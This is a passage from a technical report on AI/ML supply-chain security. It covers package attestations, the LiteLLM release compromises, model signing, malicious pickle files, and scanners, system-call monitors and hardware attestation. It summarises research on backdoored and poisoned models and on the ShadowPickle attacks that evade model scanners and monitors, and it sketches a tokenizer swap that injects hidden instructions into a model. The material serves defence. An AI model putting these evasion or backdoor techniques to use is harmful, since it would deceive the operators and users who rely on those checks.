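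PyPI has accepted attestations since November 2024. One kind links a file to the Trusted Publisher that uploaded it, and another describes the build in SLSA's format. When a project uploads an attestation, PyPI checks that the hash matches the file and that the signer is one of the project's registered publishers. At launch, pip did not check attestations during installation, so users needed another tool to check them.

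Each kind of evidence answers a different question:

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching hash | The file is the one somebody hashed earlier | Who made it and whether it is safe |
| Valid signature | Someone able to use the signer's key or account signed the file | Whether that person had permission |
| Log entry | The signature existed by a certain time | Whether anyone noticed it |
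| Provenance attestation | The build system vouched for a source and a process | Whether the source is safe and the record complete |

### What did LiteLLM's October signature prove?

After the March attack, LiteLLM planned to use signatures to protect users against stolen publishing credentials, altered files and Docker tags moved to a different image. PyPI's report on the attack (2026) recommended Trusted Publishing. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* went further, saying that Trusted Publishing prevents a compromised developer account from publishing malware.

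October disproved that, because the attacker used compromised GitHub accounts to make the official process build from a malicious repository. The checks available to a user would have gone as follows:

| Check on version 1.107.0 | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the download match PyPI's hash? | Pass |
| Is the signature valid? | Pass |
| Did LiteLLM's official release workflow build it? | Pass |
| Did the source come from LiteLLM's repository, at the commit labelled 1.107.0? | Fail |
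| Do the package's files match LiteLLM's public source? | Fail |

A user could have run the source-repository check only if the attestation recorded where the code came from, which a standard PyPI attestation probably would not have done. LiteLLM's release workflow is in a repository called project-releaser and fetches the package's code from elsewhere. The certificate behind a standard attestation records the workflow's repository and commit, so it would have identified project-releaser rather than the malicious repository. This conclusion is based on how PyPI attestations work, not on a published copy of this release's attestation.

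LiteLLM had separated its release repository from its code after March to make releases safer, but this also made the standard record less informative. The workflow could add the source repository and commit to the attestation, but the attacker had changed the release process and could have made it record a false source. That information would therefore have to come from a part of the build system that the attacker could not edit. LiteLLM could instead publish a list of approved commits of the release workflow. A user who checked the certificate against that list would have noticed the attacker's change.

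### Would LiteLLM's new signature check have helped?

LiteLLM replaced the key for signing its Docker images on 23 October and switched to keyless signing on 15 November. In December, it recommended a check that requires a signature from the release workflow on project-releaser's main branch (Releasebot, *liteLLM Release Notes*, 2026).

The malicious October release would probably have passed this check too, because the attacker used the official workflow. Keyless signing does prevent an attacker from copying a stored key and using it to sign images on any machine. To get a keyless signature in LiteLLM's name, an attacker has to run the workflow or take over the accounts and services behind it, which is harder and leaves more evidence.

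### Comparing the package with its source

Comparing the October release with the public source exposed it, but the comparison would have been awkward to automate because a rule requiring an exact match would also have rejected genuine releases. Singh found that the source archive on PyPI matched a LiteLLM commit from 08:50 UTC that day, apart from five edited files and a missing folder. Four of the edits added a harmless line about the project's readme file, and genuine releases contained the same edits.

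The fifth edit was a single line that copied the malware into the package. The source archive left out the malware, so a reviewer who checked only the archive would have had to notice that line. The wheels contained three extra files, which would have been easier to spot. The label for version 1.107.0 was another clue, because it pointed to code from 06:59 whose settings gave the version as 1.108.0.

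The public source was clean in both attacks. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* says of the March attack, "If you only audited the repo, you'd have seen nothing." Reviewers therefore have to examine the package that users install. A project could make this easier by publishing the small edits its release process normally makes, so that a tool could ignore them and report any other differences between the source and the package.

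### Signing models as well as code

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that developers should sign models for much the same reasons they sign software. An attacker can replace a model with a malicious one, or a developer can train a model on poisoned data or with a vulnerable framework. They propose that publishers use Sigstore to sign models and prove facts about the training data.

Another reason to sign weights is that nobody can spot a backdoor by reading billions of numbers, whereas a reviewer may recognise a malicious line of source code. Users therefore depend more on knowing where a model came from.

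The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025. It hashes each file in a model's folder, lists the names and hashes, and signs the list, either with Sigstore or with a key the publisher manages. Because the signature covers every file and not only the weights, changing one word in a tokenizer or chat template stored in the folder will make verification fail. Verification would therefore expose the tokenizer edits that HiddenLayer demonstrated, if they were made after the publisher signed the folder and the user checked the copy actually in use.

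Some publishers have begun signing their models, but signing is voluntary. Nvidia began signing the models in its NGC catalogue in 2025, and IBM signed its Granite 4.0 models later that year. Hugging Face has long accepted unsigned models, so users there cannot treat a missing signature as evidence of tampering.

Signatures are also less useful for the many models that people convert or fine-tune. When a volunteer converts a company's model to GGUF, as often happens, the new file has a different hash, so the company's signature no longer applies. The volunteer can sign the new file, but this shows only that the volunteer published it. The signature would still be valid if the volunteer had altered the chat template, as Fogel and colleagues did in their experiments.

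Proving facts about training data is harder than proving that a file is unchanged. A publisher can sign a dataset's hash to commit to one version, but users still need a way to know that the training used that version and nothing else. In the main attack in *(A)iSpy*, the dataset could match its signed hash while the malicious extension made one poisoned picture count as many. The developers would then unknowingly put a genuine signature on a model with a backdoor.

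### Why can a pickle file run code?

Opening some model files can run a program, which is a more immediate danger than a backdoor in the weights. PyTorch has long used the pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding Python objects. One kind of instruction finds a function by name, and another calls it with values from the file.

Ordinary models need these instructions. PyTorch uses them to rebuild the grids of numbers that hold the weights and the container that names each grid. But an attacker can use them to call a function that runs commands on the computer. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) shows that someone can add such a call to an existing model file. The malicious code runs when the victim loads the file, before the model produces any output.

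Most attackers would use this to steal data or take control of the machine. But the code could also replace the tokenizer or another function in memory.

Casey and colleagues classify seven of eight common ways to store a model as unsafe, but some need more help from the victim than others:

| Format | How an attacker could run code |
|---|---|
| Pickle, and formats built on it such as Joblib, Dill and PyTorch's usual files | By adding a function call that runs during loading |
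| HDF5, used by Keras | By adding a model layer that contains code, although newer versions of Keras restrict this |
| ONNX | By hiding code in the file's descriptive text and getting the victim to run a script that executes it |
| safetensors | Rated safe |

The case against ONNX is weak because the attack needs a separate script to read descriptive text from the model file and run it. An attacker who can get a victim to run a script hardly needs the model file. Safetensors files can also contain descriptive text, so the same attack would make them unsafe too.

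### What safetensors changes

A safetensors file contains a short header and the weights, which are stored as grids of numbers. The header lists each grid's name, size and position, and the loader copies the numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so loading the file does not run code from it unless the loader has a flaw that allows it.

The format cannot store a model's architecture, so the code that defines it comes from the Transformers library for common models and from Python files in the model's repository for others. A user who downloads safe weights and then allows the repository's code to run reintroduces the risk.

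Safetensors also doesn't change how a model's weights behave. The compiler-activated backdoor that Chen and colleagues built would work just as well in this format, and so would a malicious chat template stored in a separate file. Safetensors is still a better choice than pickle, since it removes one common way for attackers to run code and doesn't reduce the model's quality. The only precaution developers need is to avoid converting an untrusted pickle file on an important machine, because conversion usually starts by loading the file, which can run code hidden in it.

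### How model scanners work

Many models still use pickle, so hubs such as Hugging Face scan the files people upload. Static scanners read a file's instructions without running them and list the functions and modules it names. Some scanners reject a file only if it names something on a blocklist, such as a function that runs system commands, while others reject any file that names something not on an allowlist.

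Blocklists are easy to get around because Python packages contain many functions that can run code, and attackers need only one that the list omits. Allowlists are stricter but can reject harmless models that use an unusual package. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has used an allowlist by default when loading a model, so the protection applies even to unscanned files.

Dynamic scanners load the model in an isolated environment and watch for suspicious system calls, such as a request to start another program. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) report in *ShadowPickle* that one such scanner, ModelTracer, found 14 malicious models among 12,793 on Hugging Face, or about one in 900. An earlier search of about 760,000 models with a different detector found 91, or about one in 8,400. The two searches used different samples and methods, so neither rate necessarily holds for the whole site, but they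 show that malicious model files exist outside laboratories.

Like other monitors of system calls, a dynamic scanner could miss a pickle file that only replaced a function in memory.

### ShadowPickle

Pradhan and colleagues tested three new attacks against ten scanners and four model hubs, and report that the attacks evaded all of them. The first attack relies on a package from an index such as PyPI, the second on an extra file distributed with the model, and the third on replacing a module that scanners trust, though the third evaded detection only 63% of the time across the scanners.

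The researchers also compared one example of this attack with one example each of three older attacks. Five of the defences they tried performed as follows:

| Defence | Older examples detected | New example |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan on Hugging Face | 3 of 3 | Missed |
| ModelTracer | 3 of 3 | Missed |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 3 of 3 | Missed |
| VirusTotal on Hugging Face | 1 of 3 | Missed |
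| ClamAV on Hugging Face | 0 of 3 | Missed |

VirusTotal's single detection came from one of its 77 antivirus engines. The new example stayed inactive if it found signs of a virtual machine, which may explain why ModelTracer missed it. These are single examples, so the 63% figure is better evidence of how often the attack works.

If each scanner missed 63% of the files independently, three scanners together would miss 0.63³, or 25%. The real figure is probably higher, because scanners that treat the same module names as safe will tend to miss the same files.

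The attack works because an allowlist approves a name, while Python runs whatever that name refers to at the time. In the example, the file contained the name of a standard Python container that ordinary PyTorch models use, so a scanner could not forbid it without rejecting many harmless models. On the victim's machine, the name referred to the attacker's replacement. The torch.pi example also depends on Python's shared record of loaded modules.

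The danger depends on how the replacement reaches the victim's machine. If it arrives in a malicious package, the attacker can probably already run code on the machine and mainly gains concealment, because neither the package nor the model file contains the whole attack. The requests campaign similarly split its malware between two packages. The danger is greater if the replacement arrives with the model, because a user who thinks of the download as data may not check it for code.

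Pradhan and colleagues point out that existing scanners do not check whether the surrounding Python installation is intact. On a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, their recommended changes improved the score of PyTorch's restricted loader by 19% and that of Fickling, another scanner, by 5%. A hub can scan only the files it hosts, so it cannot check the user's Python installation. The company that loads the model has to do that, preferably by using a fresh environment containing only packages it has pinned by hash.

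### Genuine files and altered answers

Suppose a company follows all this advice. It downloads weights in the safetensors format with a valid signature from the model's developer, and installs PyTorch and Transformers from wheels with valid attestations. It also installs a small text-formatting package that an attacker has published through the package's official workflow, as happened in October. When the application imports it, the package replaces the tokenizer's main function, and the model starts receiving instructions that nobody at the company wrote.

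Every file is authentic, and the weights contain no code for a scanner to find. The company has correctly established where its files came from, but signatures don't cover how those files interact once loaded into memory, and the model's answers depend on that interaction.

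## Can tampering be seen in the running software?

Monitoring reveals tampering when malicious code must use the operating system, as the credential-stealing code did to read files, start programs and send data out. It usually misses code that only changes functions or numbers inside the model's own process. Checks of the process's memory can find some of these changes, and isolation limits what a malicious package can reach. But researchers have yet to demonstrate a monitor that detects the malicious runtime extension in *(A)iSpy*.

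### System calls and the credential thieves

Programs make system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system. *eBPF-Based Cybersecurity Mechanisms* (2026), a review of 54 studies, notes that file access, network traffic and program launches all cross this one boundary between programs and the kernel, which makes it a good place for a monitor.

On Linux, many monitors use eBPF, a part of the kernel that runs small checking programs when a chosen event occurs. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) compared several ways of recording kernel activity and found that only eBPF fully met its standards for efficiency, visibility and safety.

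Credential theft produces many unusual system calls. Microsoft investigated a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway, which normally receives requests and forwards them. The compromised gateway began launching command shells and Python programs, which read the environment variables of the container's main process, tried at least three ways of sending the results out, and added an SSH key so that the attackers could return. The earliest useful clue was that the gateway had launched such programs. An administrator could cause any one of these events, so Microsoft advises looking for combinations.

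The malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 left similar traces. *LiteLLM Supply Chain Breakdown* (Gilad, 2026) reports that the security company Upwind saw Python scripts on build machines decoding hidden commands and listing secrets. According to SISA's *LiteLLM supply chain compromise*, the malware also installed a background service named "System Telemetry Service" and stopped if its server's reply contained a YouTube address, probably to stay inactive while analysts studied it. This evasion works better against a sandbox than against a monitor on the victim's machine, where the attacker wants the malware to run.

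The RAGFlow break-in shows the limits of this kind of monitoring. Microsoft's records showed the new hook file and the changed startup code, but not which part of the application had let the attackers run code, because all the possible parts ran inside one server process. If the hook had altered answers instead of sending out keys, the changed files would have been the main evidence left. A malicious package might not leave even that evidence, because its files arrive during a normal installation.

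How much monitoring slows a program depends on how many system calls the program makes and how complex the rules are. In *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026), a monitor added 61 to 432 nanoseconds to a file operation that took 1,318 nanoseconds, an increase of 4.6% to 32.8%. A model spends most of its time on arithmetic, so its overall slowdown should be much smaller. *GoLeash* (2025), which blocks unexpected system calls by Go programs, reports a slowdown of 2.1%. According to the review of eBPF studies, problems can occur above 100,000 calls a second.

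### Which system calls belong to the model?

Loading one PyTorch model can cause thousands of system calls, almost all of them harmless. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, describe ModelShield, a scanner that separates the model's calls from the rest:

1. ModelShield wraps the framework's functions for loading and running models.
2. When one of these functions starts, the wrapper gives the kernel monitor a label for the current thread, the sequence of instructions being executed.
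3. The monitor attaches the label to every system call from that thread and from any threads or programs it starts.
4. ModelShield compares the labelled calls with 195 patterns of malicious activity.

According to Ali and Case, 84% of the models that an earlier monitor flagged were false alarms, because it recorded system calls without this context. ModelShield raised no false alarms on a separate test set. It also scanned 145,000 models from three public hubs and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. One of them gave an attacker remote control and had been downloaded 108 times in three days. Half the scans finished within 12.3 seconds, so a hub could scan a model before publishing it.

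Four scanners that do not run the model found between 29% and 93% of the same 41 malicious models. This comparison favours ModelShield, because the 41 exclude any malicious model it missed.

Like other system-call monitors, ModelShield misses changes confined to memory. It also relies on the framework and the kernel being intact. A compromised package in the same process could remove the wrappers, and the kernel would then record the calls but not that they came from the model.

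### What Python reports

Python can report some activity that kernel-level monitoring cannot identify. Before certain sensitive actions, it sends a notice called an audit event to any function registered to receive it. Loading a module, compiling code, opening a file and making a connection all produce these events. They can reveal an unexpected package being loaded at startup, as well as ordinary data theft.

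Audit events are much less useful against altered model behaviour. Python code that looks up its caller's variables produces an event, but so do harmless logging tools. Setting torch.pi to 3.0 produces none, because it is an ordinary assignment. Compiled code can avoid many events. According to Python's documentation, malicious code can easily disable a monitoring function that a Python program has registered. A more secure one has to be written in C and installed before Python starts.

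### Comparing functions in memory with known copies

A company can detect a replaced function by comparing it with the original. It could start its application on a clean machine, record a hash of each function's compiled instructions, and then do the same on the live service. If a package had replaced the tokenizer's main function, that function's two hashes would differ. Comparing names and stated origins would not be enough, since a replacement can copy both.

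Some differences will be harmless. RNGGuard, a defence described in *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026), protects random numbers by replacing PyTorch's random functions in memory, the same method *DiffusionHijack* uses to attack them. ModelShield also replaces functions. The company therefore needs a list of approved replacements, with a hash for each.

A function's behaviour can also change while its instructions stay the same. Code that multiplies a number by torch.pi has the same instructions whether torch.pi is 3.14159 or 3.0. A thorough check has to include every variable and function the code refers to, and everything those refer to in turn.

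*Training Witnesses* (2026), a system for verifying how a model was trained, avoids much of this work by restricting what its protected functions may do. It rejects functions that read changeable lists from elsewhere in the program, alter outside variables or import modules. These rules suit a few short functions, but a library as large as PyTorch could not follow them. Even for short functions, the paper describes the protection as "best-effort", because the user's code runs in the same Python process.

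### Why Gao and colleagues call these checks infeasible

Gao and colleagues argue that a program cannot reliably check its own memory for tampering. Their example is a check that hashes a loaded module and compares the result with a trusted value. A compromised package shares memory with the check and the trusted value, so it could make the hashing function return the expected hash, replace the trusted value with the hash of the altered module, or replace the whole check with a function that always reports success. Adding another check would not help, because the package could overwrite that too.

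This argument rules out guaranteed detection, but "infeasible" is too strong for a check meant to catch only some attackers. To evade the check, an attacker has to know that it exists and how it works. Someone who publishes malware for thousands of companies cannot anticipate every private check, and the attackers behind the March LiteLLM releases did not even prevent their malware from crashing machines. An attacker who had studied one company's code would be much harder to catch.

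Gao and colleagues suggest that security-critical AI software should move from Python to compiled languages, which offer more protection. This would make functions harder to replace, but compiled libraries in the same process still share memory, and the extension in *(A)iSpy* was written in C++.

### Does a check from outside the process work?

A separate program could read the model process's memory and do the comparison itself. Gao and colleagues dismiss this option in one sentence as "overly complicated", but it avoids their main objection. If the checker runs under a different account with higher privileges, the operating system prevents an ordinary package from changing the checker's functions or trusted hashes.

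Profilers such as py-spy already read another process's memory to find out which Python functions are running. An integrity checker would also have to locate Python's table of loaded modules and follow it to each function. It could pause the process so that nothing changed during the check.

Several problems remain:

- **Timing:** A package can replace a function briefly and restore it before the next check. Frequent checks at random times make this riskier for the attacker but also slow the service.
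- **Data:** A package can change the input or the noise behind an image without leaving an altered function. These numbers differ on every request, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with.
- **GPU memory:** The weights and intermediate results are usually on the graphics processor, which the checker would need another way to read.
- **Malicious originals:** If a library was already malicious when the company installed it, the copy in memory matches the file on disk. The trusted hash has to come from a clean release.
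- **Maintenance:** Python arranges its objects differently from version to version, so an update can break the checker.

The company would also have to trust the kernel, because a package that controlled the kernel could give the checker false data. An outside check is therefore feasible but incomplete, and probably worthwhile only for a service whose software rarely changes.

### Can monitoring find a malicious runtime extension?

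A runtime extension does not have to replace any function, because the runtime calls it through an official interface. The simplest defence is to check the extensions and compiled libraries a process has loaded against an approved list. *(A)iSpy* acknowledges that auditing library files and startup code is still a viable defence.

The list needs file hashes as well as names. In one experiment, the malicious operation had the same name and namespace as a genuine Microsoft operation, so a list of names would have looked normal. If the company has approved a malicious release, however, its hash will also match, and only the extension's behaviour can reveal the tampering.

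The researchers tested whether simple measurements of a running model could reveal tampering. For each input, they recorded every layer's share of zero values, entropy (how varied the values were), mean, standard deviation and time taken. They collected 150 records without an attack and 150 with the extension attacking, 50 for each of three kinds of attack. One kind damaged accuracy in general, one affected a chosen group of inputs, and one used a backdoor.

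They trained a random forest, a standard classifier, to tell attacked runs from clean ones. In each of ten rounds, they trained it on 270 records and tested it on the other 30. Its average ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a random attacked run as more suspicious than a random clean one, was 0.492. Guessing would score 0.5. The detector classified 48% of runs correctly, slightly fewer than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

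This is good evidence that these five measurements are a poor basis for a detector, but the sample was small. With 150 records of each kind, the true score is between about 0.43 and 0.56 by a rough calculation, so a detector of this type could still be slightly useful, but not strong. Averages over a whole layer also hide small changes, so a detector using individual values or changes over time might do better.

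Despite the failure, a few ordinary test pictures would expose the strongest form of one of the three attacks, the one on general accuracy, because it does so much damage.

### Four proposed controls

*(A)iSpy* suggests several other ways to control or detect malicious extensions but leaves them for future work. Nobody has yet shown that any of them works against the attack.

| Control | How it would help | Main difficulty |
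|---|---|---|
| Access rules for each extension | Limit the numbers an extension can read or change | Legitimate extensions need similar access |
| Logs of changes to the model's graph | Record which operations an extension added | Optimised graphs have no standard version |
| Reruns on an independent backend | Repeat some steps with different software and compare the results | Harmless numerical differences |
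| Power and traffic counters | Detect extra computation or copying | Small attacks may be lost in normal variation |

Access rules would work only if something outside the extension enforced them, because an extension could bypass a rule that existed only in the runtime's interface. Enforcement would probably require separate memory, which would sacrifice the speed that runtimes gain by giving extensions direct access. Graph logs would slow the runtime less and would help an investigator if the extension could not edit them. But the log alone would not identify an attack, because an approved optimisation may also add or merge operations.

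Reruns look more promising for the main training attack. The extension put its poisoned picture into the next 200 batches and multiplied the resulting gradients by five, a change much larger than ordinary rounding differences. With 128 pictures per batch, a common size, one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures would take 391 batches, and the attack would affect about half of them. The chance that ten randomly chosen batches would all be unaffected is less than one in a thousand.

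The rerun would have to start from the stored training pictures, because the batch in memory might already contain the extra one. It would also need the weights saved before the step and a record of any random cropping. This reasoning applies only to training, because a finished model with a rare trigger would behave normally in almost every rerun.

Traffic counters could expose one version of the extension, which copied 384 kilobytes of internal values from the graphics processor to main memory on every request. A classifier normally returns only a few numbers, so the extra traffic should stand out. A version that only changed the model's scores would not need to copy these values. The paper also reports that an attack on finished models in ONNX Runtime added about 2 to 5 milliseconds per input. The delay might be noticeable on a small, fast model if the company had timings from clean software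 for comparison.

### Separate processes and restricted traffic

Packages share memory only within a process, so splitting an application into separate processes limits what each package can reach. Suppose the shop splits its chatbot into three. One process receives and formats the customer's message, another runs the safety check, and a third holds the tokenizer and the model. A malicious text-formatting package in the first process could still alter the message, but it could not replace the tokenizer's functions.

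If the formatting process both requests the safety check and sends the message to the model, it can submit a harmless message for checking and send the model a different one. The safety process should therefore pass the text it has approved directly to the model process. The shop still has to trust the kernel, the safety process and every package loaded alongside the model, including PyTorch.

Passing text between processes takes very little time. An uncompressed picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels is about 3 megabytes, which a machine can copy in about 0.3 milliseconds at 10 gigabytes a second.

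The shop can also block all outgoing connections except those to the model providers and services that the application needs, as Microsoft recommends. A list of exact addresses would have blocked the March malware, whose server had an address resembling LiteLLM's. The shop would have to filter DNS queries too, since the fake torchtriton package used them to send out stolen files. A process that only runs a local model may need no internet access.

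These restrictions are effective enough that *(A)iSpy* presents an attack designed to avoid them. Its extension opens no connections and starts no programs, because standard monitoring would catch either. It hides stolen training settings in the model's weights or answers, which the company has to release for the product to work. The company therefore still has to trust whatever produces those answers.

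### What does hardware attestation add?

Confidential computing protects software from the people who run the machine. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system does not have, and recent Nvidia GPUs support this protection too. Before sending any data, a customer can request an attestation, a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. If someone has altered PyTorch in the machine's image, as the anonymous letter about ByteDance alleged, the measurement will not match the expected one.

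*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured how confidential computing affects the performance of a server with eight Nvidia B200 processors. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, but they compared the same machine with the protection on and off.

| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Answers from one GPU, well configured | Under 1% |
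| Answers from four GPUs, well configured | About 1.5% |
| Answers from eight GPUs, well configured | About 3% |
| Answers from one GPU, unmodified serving software | About 35% to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

Much of the slowdown on one GPU comes from the encrypted commands that the main processor sends to it. Each took about 12 millionths of a second longer than usual, and producing one token can require well over a hundred of them. Recording the whole sequence and sending it as a single command removes most of the delay. In a synthetic test, this cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%. Training is slower mainly because the GPUs must encrypt the large amounts of data they exchange.

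Adding attestation to a confidential machine need not slow the model further. *EnclaveX* (2026) found no extra slowdown while a language model was answering, because its software handles the attestation and takes no part in producing the answers. Older hardware protects less. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 encrypts data moving between the main processor and the GPU, but not the GPU's own memory or its direct links to other GPUs. The newer B100 also encrypts the memory and these links.

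Attestation still requires trust in the hardware manufacturer and everything inside the measured image. If a company builds a malicious release of LiteLLM into its image and approves the result, the hardware will correctly confirm that the approved image is running. The launch measurement also does not cover functions that a package replaces or code that it downloads after launch. Asad and Grunseid tested only the system's speed, not its security.

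Confidential computing can make some monitoring harder. It disables detailed profiling of the GPU to prevent leaks, so the company loses one way to notice unexpected activity there. The encryption also stops a memory checker on the host from reading the model's process, so the checker would have to run inside the protected machine, under an account that the packages it checks cannot control.

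## How much does model behaviour change by accident?

An untampered model can answer the same prompt differently because its server is busier, its hardware has changed or a library has been updated. In one test of two open models, changing only the server load altered the wording of 37% of one model's answers to maths problems and 60% of the other's, though it rarely changed the final result. Software faults have done more damage, and some lasted for weeks. These accidental changes make tampering with a small effect hard to recognise.

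### Sampling and rounding

The most obvious source of variation is the random choice of tokens. Users can avoid it by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token. Answers still vary in practice because of rounding.

Suppose a computer keeps only three digits of each result and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. The total depends on where it starts:

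- **(1,230 + 4) + 4:** The first sum, 1,234, rounds to 1,230. Adding the second 4 gives 1,234 again, which rounds to 1,230.
- **1,230 + (4 + 4):** The first sum is 8. Adding it to 1,230 gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

Real computers keep more digits, but the effect remains. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, a program added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The exact total was zero, but the program produced 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

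Such a tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model chooses, as it did with nearly tied answers in the image classifiers. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the output can change too.

Anyone who wants to compare two runs of a model has to hold several things constant:

| Source of variation | What changes | How to hold it constant |
|---|---|---|
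| Sampling | The random numbers that choose tokens | Use a fixed seed or temperature zero |
| Batch size | The order of additions | Use a deterministic mode |
| Hardware | The order and method of calculation | Use the same kind of processor |
| Library version | The code that does the arithmetic | Pin every package |
| Quantization | The precision of the stored numbers | Use the same file and settings |

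Quantization means storing a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so a quantized model has different weights and will sometimes give different answers. Some systems also round the intermediate results, using one scale for all the requests they process together. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that this scale depends on the whole group, so one user's request can affect how another's results are rounded.

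### Eighty answers to one question

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The larger group must have split many more times later.

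Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation in model behaviour to the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. Many engineers had blamed the graphics processor's cores, which can finish their work in a different order each time, but the lab got identical results when it repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect with four numbers, a, b, c and d. When a request is alone, two parts of the processor share the work and calculate (a + b) + (c + d). When four requests arrive together, each part has enough to do without sharing, so a single part adds all of a request's numbers in order, as ((a + b) + c) + d. Users cannot see how many other people are using the server, so the change looks random to them.

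The serving engine, the software that schedules these requests, can also change the result. It may process a long prompt in one piece or several, or reuse stored calculations from an earlier request. *Vosti* (2026) therefore argues that consistent arithmetic is not enough to keep results consistent if the engine gives it different inputs.

Xin and colleagues measured how much this matters on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 maths word problems. They ran two models at temperature zero under three levels of load:

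| Measurement | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems on which the text changed | 790 (60%) | 484 (37%) |
| Problems on which the final answer changed | 33 (2.5%) | 16 (1.2%) |
| Accuracy across the three loads | 93.7% to 94.0% | 94.6% to 94.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed, presumably because some answers became right while others became wrong. Hosted models can vary much more. Zhao and colleagues cite a gap of up to 70% between the best and worst scores in repeated runs that should have been identical.

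### Making the answers repeat

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations that add up long lists of numbers, so that each adds them in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical, but the software ran more slowly. A server running a smaller model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with its normal settings, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

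SGLang, a serving engine that competes with vLLM, adopted these operations later the same month, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Both engines now have a deterministic mode, but users must turn it on. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page still describes its mode as beta, although the page lists dozens of tested models and the mode supports processors from Nvidia, AMD and Intel.

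SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* page explains how to repeat answers above temperature zero by fixing the seed for each request. However, Xin and colleagues found that the output still changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used a different sampling method.

Few companies use these modes for customers, probably because they are slow. In an example in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed deterministic output cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%. Xin and colleagues found that the two engines' deterministic modes took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as their normal modes. The worst slowdowns occurred on servers that received requests faster than they could answer them.

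Newer designs add much less delay. Detent keeps most of the fast operations but prevents batch size from affecting which ones the engine uses, and took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal. CoRun processes each new prompt alone and then pads every batch to the same size. Neither guarantees the same answer on another kind of processor or after a software update. A company that compares its live service with a reference run on software it believes to be clean therefore has to use the same hardware and software versions for both.

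### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Rounding usually changes which of two reasonable tokens a model picks. Faults in the serving software can make its answers plainly worse, as happened to Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the causes:

| Fault | Models | Began | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | From 4 September |
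| A wrong setting corrupted the output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
| A compiler bug disrupted the choice of tokens | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The first fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. On Google's cloud, the fault affected less than 0.0004% of requests, so a customer testing there would almost certainly have missed it.

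The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious errors in code. Anthropic does not report what share of requests this fault or the compiler bug affected.

The compiler bug followed an earlier rounding problem. Anthropic's models calculated token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. Different parts of the program could then get different results for which token was most probable, and the program sometimes dropped that token. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August they fixed the rounding problem and removed the workaround, which exposed a separate bug in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. This bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it also depended on which operations ran nearby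 and whether debugging tools were on.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month. The first fault ran for 30 days before the first fix. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company also relied too heavily on noisy tests and did not run them continuously on the live systems. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen faults.

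A fault of this size is hard to see in a test score. If 0.8% of requests go wrong, a test of 1,000 questions will contain about eight of them, which lowers the score by at most about 0.8 percentage points. That is smaller than the margin of error for a score near 94% on GSM8K, which is about 1.3 points.

### Similar cases since then

OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its coding agent, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports several small problems but no single cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. A sampling bug made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

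The team also compared the exact tokens that reached the model across several months of software versions. It found two extra newline characters around the tool descriptions and concluded that they were harmless. The same comparison could expose an instruction added by a compromised tokenizer or chat template, if the attacker could not alter the token record.

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces this to three changes in the software around the model:

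- **4 March:** Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
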